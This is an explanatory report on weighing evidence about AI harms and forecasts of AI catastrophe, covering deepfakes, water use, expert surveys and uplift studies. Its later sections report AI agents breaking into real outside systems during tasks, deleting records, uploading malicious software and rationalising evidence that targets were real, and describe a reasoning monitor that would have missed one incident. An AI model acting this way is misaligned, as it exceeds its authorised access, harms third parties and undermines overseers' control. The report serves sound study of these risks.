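In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant admitted commissioning the call. The deception is well documented, but Biden won anyway, and nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of it.

The broader studies of 2024 found less deception than many had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

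Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of their cases. Some Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Counts of viral cases don't measure what AI adds.

None of this proves the effect was zero. An election happens once, with no comparison group, so researchers could not detect the effect of a fake that swayed one voter in a thousand. Shortly before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote but might have received a slightly larger share without the video.

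Experiments can measure persuasion more directly. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The conversations caused this shift, but only people who had agreed to take part were studied. The shift alone also doesn't establish harm, because honest arguments can persuade people too.

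People have used AI to deceive voters, but there is no good evidence that this has changed who won an election. The reassuring counts are from 2024, and AI-generated video has become much more convincing since then.

### Data-centre water use

Water ought to be easier to measure than persuasion, but one of the best-known figures was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Google's filing put the data centre's use at up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. A government document listed the residents' use as about 5.1 million litres a year, but the correct unit was cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each, so the residents used about 5.1 billion litres a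 year.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed the problem by dividing the total by the population. Each resident would have had about 0.2 litres a day, less than a person needs to drink. Hao (2025) confirmed the error and published a correction, which lowered the ratio from 1,045 to 1.045. The data centre could therefore use slightly more water than the residents.

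Even the corrected figure is a maximum. Masley points out that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw as much water but used only about 20 percent of it. At that rate, the Chilean data centre would use about a fifth as much as the residents. Hao replies that there is no agreed amount by which to reduce the maximum, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain, where it sought 48 percent more. The maximum is the right number for an official deciding on a permit, but someone recording harm needs to know how much water a data centre actually took, and this one was only a proposal.

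Hao also corrected the book's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year globally by 2027. That range was the source study's estimate of withdrawals, which include water that power stations take from a river and then put back. The study's estimate of consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about 9 percent as large.

Errors like these can remain in one source after another has corrected them. *AI wants our water*, a page from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, says the Cerrillos data centre would use 7.6 million litres a day, and that this is roughly as much as the community uses in a year. By Hao's corrected figures, the community uses that much in about half a day.

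The harm a data centre does by taking water depends on the source as well as the volume, so even a correct volume is not enough to measure it. A million litres from a full river may hurt nobody, but the same amount from a shrinking aquifer may leave farmers short. Showing harm requires local evidence of shortages, higher prices or damaged rivers, and a comparison with what other users took.

### Sexualised deepfakes

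Sexualised deepfakes are fake images that show real people naked or in sexual situations. They affect huge numbers of people, as the other harms in this section may, but the evidence for them is strong. Much of the harm is the making and sharing of the image, so the image itself is evidence that the harm occurred, and researchers don't need a comparison group to show it.

The largest known episode began in late December 2025, after the social network X made it easy to edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok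 had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

These numbers have weaknesses. The campaign group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it didn't know which images were edits of real photographs or whether the people in them had consented. Its estimate for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. But even if nine-tenths of the 3 million images were harmless, one chatbot would still have produced 300,000 harmful ones in less than two weeks.

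Surveys give a rough count of victims rather than images. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. These figures leave out victims who never find out, and may include people who wrongly suspect that a fake of them exists.

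For this harm, prevalence is close to a measure of AI's causal effect. People could fake nude photographs long before AI, but it took skill and time, and it is hard to believe that X's users would have made millions of them by hand in 11 days. There is less evidence on how badly the images affect victims over the following years.

### Grading the evidence

The five harms get separate grades for whether the events happen and whether AI causes the injury, because the two often differ:

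| Harm | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that AI causes it | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot use | Strong for suicidal users, moderate for harmful replies | Weak for the total, better in a few cases | Deaths caused minus deaths prevented |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Strong in US payrolls, mixed elsewhere | Moderate | How much is due to education, remote work and the pandemic |
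| Election deception | Strong for individual fakes | Weak for any effect on results | Votes changed |
| Data-centre water use | Moderate for volumes | Weak for injury to other users | Local shortages |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Strong | Strong | Long-term effects on victims |

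## Judging a stated probability of AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so most of the evidence about its probability comes from asking people. In mid-2026 a reader could find panels of experts giving 1 percent, 5 percent and 21.5 percent. The experts considered different events, over different periods and under different assumptions, and the researchers chose them and combined their answers in different ways. A reader needs to know these details to interpret a stated probability.

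### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough attempt so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The rest were mostly experts on particular threats, such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Everyone made individual forecasts, then argued about them in teams over four stages, with prizes for good written arguments.

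Rewarding accuracy is hard when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the others would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. The hope is that participants who expect the others to think hard will do best by thinking hard themselves.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's account of the AI questions, gives these median forecasts:

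| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 or one in 50, depending on the date chosen, so a journalist could truthfully report either figure. The figures for 2100 also fall by a factor of four to six when the event is near-extinction rather than mass death.

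When both groups estimated the probability of the same event by 2100, the AI experts' figure was still nearly six times the superforecasters'. The two groups really do disagree, though only 30 AI experts answered the question. Months of argument changed few minds.

The reciprocal scores are weak evidence for choosing between the two groups. Participants who predicted the others' forecasts well tended to give lower risks, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 3 percent for 2100 instead of 12 percent, but that fifth was five people. The superforecasters earned their high scores by predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

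The participants' views on money are at least as useful to a budget-holder. The organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests they saw work on AI as underfunded. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these threats, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first.

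### Forecasts with a condition attached

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its ninth round of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, produced the 1 percent and 5 percent used for Programme B.

Each number assumes a particular pace of AI progress, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. The 1 percent figure assumes slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. The 5 percent figure assumes rapid progress, in which AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. To get a single probability, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, the probability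 would be 3 percent.

Almost any forecast like this rests on a less obvious assumption about how people will respond to the danger. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would reach a tenth of the world's population because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. An agency that cut its work on AI catastrophe because experts gave it a low probability might therefore be removing one of the reasons the probability was low.

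The forecasters also had to decide what counts as an AI catastrophe. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, and the chance of one from any cause at 15 percent. Those who attributed most of the total to AI argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By that standard, a nuclear war might count as AI-related because one side's early-warning system used AI, even if the war would have happened anyway.

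### What a lower threshold does

The 21.5 percent comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, each rating only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

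Assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts gave the top level an average of 21.5 points for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that could help to cause mass harm through weapons, hacking or deception. The average fell to 12 with what the researchers called pragmatic safeguards.

The top level starts at a million deaths, while the toll in the tournament and in LEAP is 800 times as high. Harm can also reach the top level without any deaths, through $100 billion in financial losses or a severe enough loss of privacy, rights or democracy. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI causes only part of those losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than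 that every year.

Among ordinary harms, the experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8 percent probability of causing a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. Even with safeguards, they gave environmental harm 12 percent, inequality and unemployment 11 percent, and every one of the 24 risks at least 5 percent. Those risks include unfair discrimination, so the experts considered catastrophic discrimination within five years at least as likely as the LEAP panel considered the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 under rapid progress.

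"Catastrophic" means different things in the two studies, and that comparison would be absurd if it didn't. The Delphi study's top level for unequal treatment is "systemic oppression at global scale", which is terrible but different from mass death. Not everyone who rated discrimination thought even that was possible. One expert, whose reasoning the researchers published, put 70 points on the middle level, 30 on the next one up, and none on catastrophe.

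LEAP allows an estimate of how much of the gap between the studies comes from the threshold, because the same panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this event a 62 percent chance by 2050, 12 to 62 times the panel's figures for a catastrophe by that date. The panel also gave it a one-in-four chance by 2031, or closer to one in six if that figure is conditional on the event happening by 2050.

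| Panel | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI-related deaths of more than 10 percent of people | 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
| LEAP | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% to 25% |
| Delphi | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

Most of the gap disappears once the events are roughly comparable. Some of it remains because the LEAP figure covers every kind of AI accident or misuse and a much lower death toll, while the Delphi figure covers one of 24 risks.

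The way the Delphi team collected and combined answers may explain part of the remainder. They report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the tournament and LEAP used medians. Dividing points among five boxes may also push small probabilities upwards. The format is awkward for an expert who believes the answer is one in a thousand, and an expert with no idea could put 20 in each box, which is close to 21.5. The experts didn't simply spread their points evenly, though, because their average severity for this risk was well above the middle of the scale.

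Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," their co-author Peter Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that most risk-governance frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The frameworks the study cites are American dam-safety guidelines, but a limit on the chance of people drowning is a poor guide to how much financial loss a society should tolerate.

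An agency that missed the difference in thresholds could wrongly use 21.5 percent in the calculation for Programme B. It would then expect the programme to prevent 17,200 deaths, which would make Programme A's 1,000 look trivial. But Programme B's catastrophe kills 800 million people by 2050, and nobody in the Delphi study gave a probability for that. The superforecasters in the tournament gave 0.73 percent, which reduces the expected number of deaths prevented to 584.

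### Who answers the question

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and the lowest was 5 percent.

The question did not mention AI and covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so reporting the result as "AI safety leaders see a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone" would be inaccurate. Some respondents thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control, and added that such a future might not even be bad.

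The larger problem is selection. People go to a summit on existential risk because they have already concluded that the risk deserves their time, and someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 probably works on something else. The middle half of the summit answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, so the 25th percentile at the summit was higher than the 75th percentile among those experts. The summit's broader question accounts for some of the difference, but there is no way to tell how much.

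Because of this selection, the 25 percent figure describes the views of people at one meeting, and surveying more people like them would not make it a better estimate of the danger. The attendees could still be right. Volcanologists probably worry about eruptions more than the rest of us do, but they also know more about them.

The Delphi study has a milder version of this problem. Some of its experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, where they may have been especially worried.

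### The case against using any of these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

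The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents. Statisticians call these events a reference class. Forecasters have proposed reference classes for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster with no similar past events to count can sometimes use a theory instead. No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments behave, and nobody has a theory of either that is nearly as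 reliable.

That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might come up with. For example, participants suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that a worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile of experts) gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times as high as that of an unworried superforecaster (at the 25th percentile of superforecasters).

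People often trust a weather forecaster with a good track record without asking for reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, use a thought experiment to argue that one can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small probabilities.

Forecaster F reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same, but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A referee gives each forecast a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. How many forecasts does the referee need to tell that F is the better forecaster?

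1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which is one event in 100.
2. On those events, F's expected score is better by an average of about 0.0025 (a quarter of G's 1 percent floor).
3. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore 0.0025 ÷ 100, or 0.000025.
4. Luck also affects the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the typical error in an average of N scores is √(0.1 ÷ N).
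5. That error shrinks to 0.000025 only when N reaches 160 million.

To be 95 percent sure that F would come out ahead, the referee would need several times more. The essay's estimate, "on the order of a hundred million", is if anything too low. Under the Brier score, another common method that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the number needed is about a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the result assumes that F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. The referee would then need about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if all of them concern events with a true probability below 1 percent. On those 1,000, G's forecasts imply about ten events, but only about five will happen. So a patient research group could, in principle, detect exaggeration of small probabilities.

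This does not validate forecasts of AI catastrophe. Nobody has a thousand resolved questions about events of that kind, and a forecaster who is good at judging rare floods or coups may still be bad at judging AI. The argument about reference classes therefore matters most, and the hundred million adds less than it seems to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and omit them because, in their view, anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the estimate.

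### Two replies

Molly Hickman, who analysed data for the 2022 tournament and later worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. To judge either statement, a reader needs to know how large a risk or increase they mean. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret phrases like "highly unlikely" very differently.

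Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers published confident articles on both sides of the question of whether Russia would invade. On Metaculus, the combined forecast probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast summarized the evidence better than the headlines did, and readers could see it change.

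The example is good evidence that people can forecast wars a few weeks ahead when satellite photographs of troops are arriving daily, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast events in 2100. Hickman's narrower point is harder to dismiss. An agency that funds Programme A because the probability of catastrophe is "too speculative" has still made a decision, and would presumably make a different one if it thought the probability was 30 percent. Stating a number at least lets others see and dispute the assumption.

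In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson responds to the claim about reference classes. He proposes splitting the catastrophe into steps, finding precedents for each one, and multiplying the probabilities. For the step in which AI surpasses humans in general, a forecaster can look at the games and tests where it already does. For the step in which its goals conflict with ours, the precedents include systems that have misbehaved, such as one that was supposed to sort data but deleted it. For the last step, the precedents are the many species that humans and invasive animals have driven to extinction.

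The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made an estimate of this kind, which Hadshar summarises. It concerns AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and it runs up to 2070:

- People become able to build such systems at a reasonable cost: 65 percent.
- If so, they have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 percent.
- If so, it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
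- If so, some of these systems seek power on a scale that does more than about $1 trillion in damage: 65 percent.

The product of these probabilities is about 14 percent. Multiplying them is valid because each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened.

Splitting the estimate into steps helps, because a reader can now dispute a particular step instead of the whole number. But the result is still sensitive to the value given to each step. Adding ten percentage points to every step raises it to 25 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6 percent. Tokson's precedents don't establish those values either. The program that deleted its data shows that AI systems can go wrong in the way the third step requires, but it gives no basis for choosing 40 percent over 10 or 80. Extinct species don't provide a probability either, because many other species have survived alongside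 humans, and it isn't obvious which group we would resemble.

Tokson has therefore moved the reference class problem into the separate steps without solving it. The advantage is that researchers can study some of the steps long before any catastrophe.

### How the forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organisers compared them with the forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the AI experts had underestimated AI. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given the outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the AI experts 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal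 standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and the experts 8.6 percent.

The four surprises are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because they were not independent. If AI progresses faster than expected in general, it will beat expectations on most tests at once. The forecasters were also too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

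Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming nothing would change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one famous scientist's opinion.

The organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so the track record doesn't favour either side. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It gives little support to Hickman's suggestion that people whom AI progress keeps surprising deserve less trust about where it leads, which would count against the superforecasters and their low estimates.

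Two of their other claims are less well supported. They wrote that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', but the superforecasters turned out to be no more accurate. They also recommended that governments use forecasts of AI milestones instead of extinction, but both groups' milestone forecasts were wrong.

The forecasters' estimates of AI's danger depended partly on how fast they expected it to progress. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given AI a median 0.225 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked them in that survey to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour, they gave extinction a 1 percent chance. The AI experts went from 2 percent to 6 percent. So a superforecaster who now accepts having underestimated the speed of AI has reason to raise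 the estimate several times over, but only to about 1 percent. Most of the disagreement with the experts would remain, because it concerns what powerful AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

A follow-up to the tournament used a different method and reached a similar result. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing, and both groups learned to summarise the other's case well. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's went from 25 percent to 20 percent.

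Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. In eight weeks of discussion, they could not establish which reference class was right.

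The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people very unhappy. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon the harm would happen.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers discovering that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics had little patience for theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would shift their views, and the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years went by without one. Even so, the institute calculated that learning whether this had happened could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the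 two groups.

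## Measuring the steps that could lead to catastrophe

Researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, even though they can't run a trial of the catastrophe itself. For example, they can measure whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a virus, or how readily an AI system breaks into other people's computers. Splitting a scenario into steps, as Tokson suggested, makes it possible to use this evidence.

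Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent, and attributes a fifth of that to one scenario, in which a group uses AI to start a deadly pandemic. After reading a new study, the forecaster decides that such a group is twice as likely to succeed in making a pathogen as previously thought. The numbers are invented, and each step's probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

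| | Before the study | Success in making a pathogen doubles | More groups also try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group seriously tries to start a pandemic with AI's help | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| It makes and releases a working pathogen | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| The pandemic kills 800 million people | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Whole scenario | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| All other AI catastrophes | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total | 1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
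| Deaths Programme B prevents in expectation | 800 | 960 | 1,040 |

Doubling the probability of one step doubles the probability of the whole scenario, because the scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. But the total probability of AI catastrophe rises by only a fifth, because the study doesn't change the estimates for other kinds of AI catastrophe. Programme B would still prevent fewer deaths than the 1,000 Programme A would prevent.

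The study might also change the estimate for a neighbouring step. If making a pathogen gets easier, more groups may try, and raising the chance of a serious attempt from 40 to 50 percent is enough to put B ahead. A forecaster who changes only the estimate for the step the study measured could therefore recommend the wrong programme.

The evidence on these steps is uneven. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but misusing a chatbot falls far short of a serious attempt at mass murder. Historians can estimate how many people past pandemics killed, but nobody can start a new one as a test. Researchers have made more progress in measuring the laboratory work.

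### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The best evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

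Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The experts and superforecasters seem to have overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated how well it would do on tests.

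AI looks more useful in the partial results. Among people with AI, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of nearly all the intermediate stages. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact because the planned one had so few successes to work with, and the estimate therefore deserves less weight.

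*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger benefit on biology problems that people solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they mainly needed to see the work done. A forecaster who quadrupled the estimated chance of someone making a pathogen because of Zhang's result would be ignoring the practical skill required.

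Active Site's trial is a poor guide to what a real group could do today. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real group would have to find for itself, but a real group might include a trained biologist, and current AI models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Someone who expected those older models to double a beginner's chances should probably lower that estimate somewhat. However, the trial doesn't show that AI makes no difference, and its upper limit of 2.62 should not reassure anyone about newer models.

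### AI agents that broke into real systems

In other scenarios, nobody intends a disaster. An AI system takes a harmful action that its developer didn't want, people fail to stop it, and the system gains the means to kill on a huge scale. There is now good evidence that AI systems sometimes take such unwanted actions.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to it.

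- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped once it had worked out that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from various points, the model usually kept attacking.
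- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It later also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. To test this, researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

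Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Still, Anthropic's later assessment is less flattering to the company than its first explanation, which is some reason to trust the later one.

It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, but this rate means little because much of the work searched had nothing to do with hacking. In a simulated exercise with a similar flaw, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. To estimate the risk, a forecaster would also need to know how often models will face such situations.

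Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything, but an incident at OpenAI makes this less reassuring. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had the job of researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

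Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened during training and involved an internal model without the safeguards of the company's public products. The missing safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the agent, but not why a request for research led to a break-in.

Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a page that required no login. Documents released in November better support the government's account, because they show that the agency's security staff confirmed a vulnerability.

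There is evidence for the wider pattern beyond the Medicare case. Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found the same group of agents using real attack techniques against other websites during routine data gathering. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) adds that the breaches affected a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department.

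### How far an incident should move the estimate

These incidents show that AI systems sometimes break into outside systems while pursuing an assigned task, but not how likely this is to end in mass death.

A forecaster can still use them. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50 percent chance that an AI system would ever do this. That step has now happened, so its probability becomes 100 percent, and the probability of the whole scenario doubles if the probabilities of the other steps stay the same. Someone who had given it 90 percent should raise the scenario's probability by only a ninth. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an incident and still reasonably react very differently if only one of them had expected it.

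The incidents also give a little evidence about the later steps. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. This is mildly reassuring, though seven runs are too few to show that such behaviour is rare.

The evidence on whether people could stop a dangerous system is mixed. OpenAI has cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned and says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them. But a separate Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

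### Writing scenarios for insurers

Researchers can test a step only if someone has thought of it. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of the Claude incidents, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

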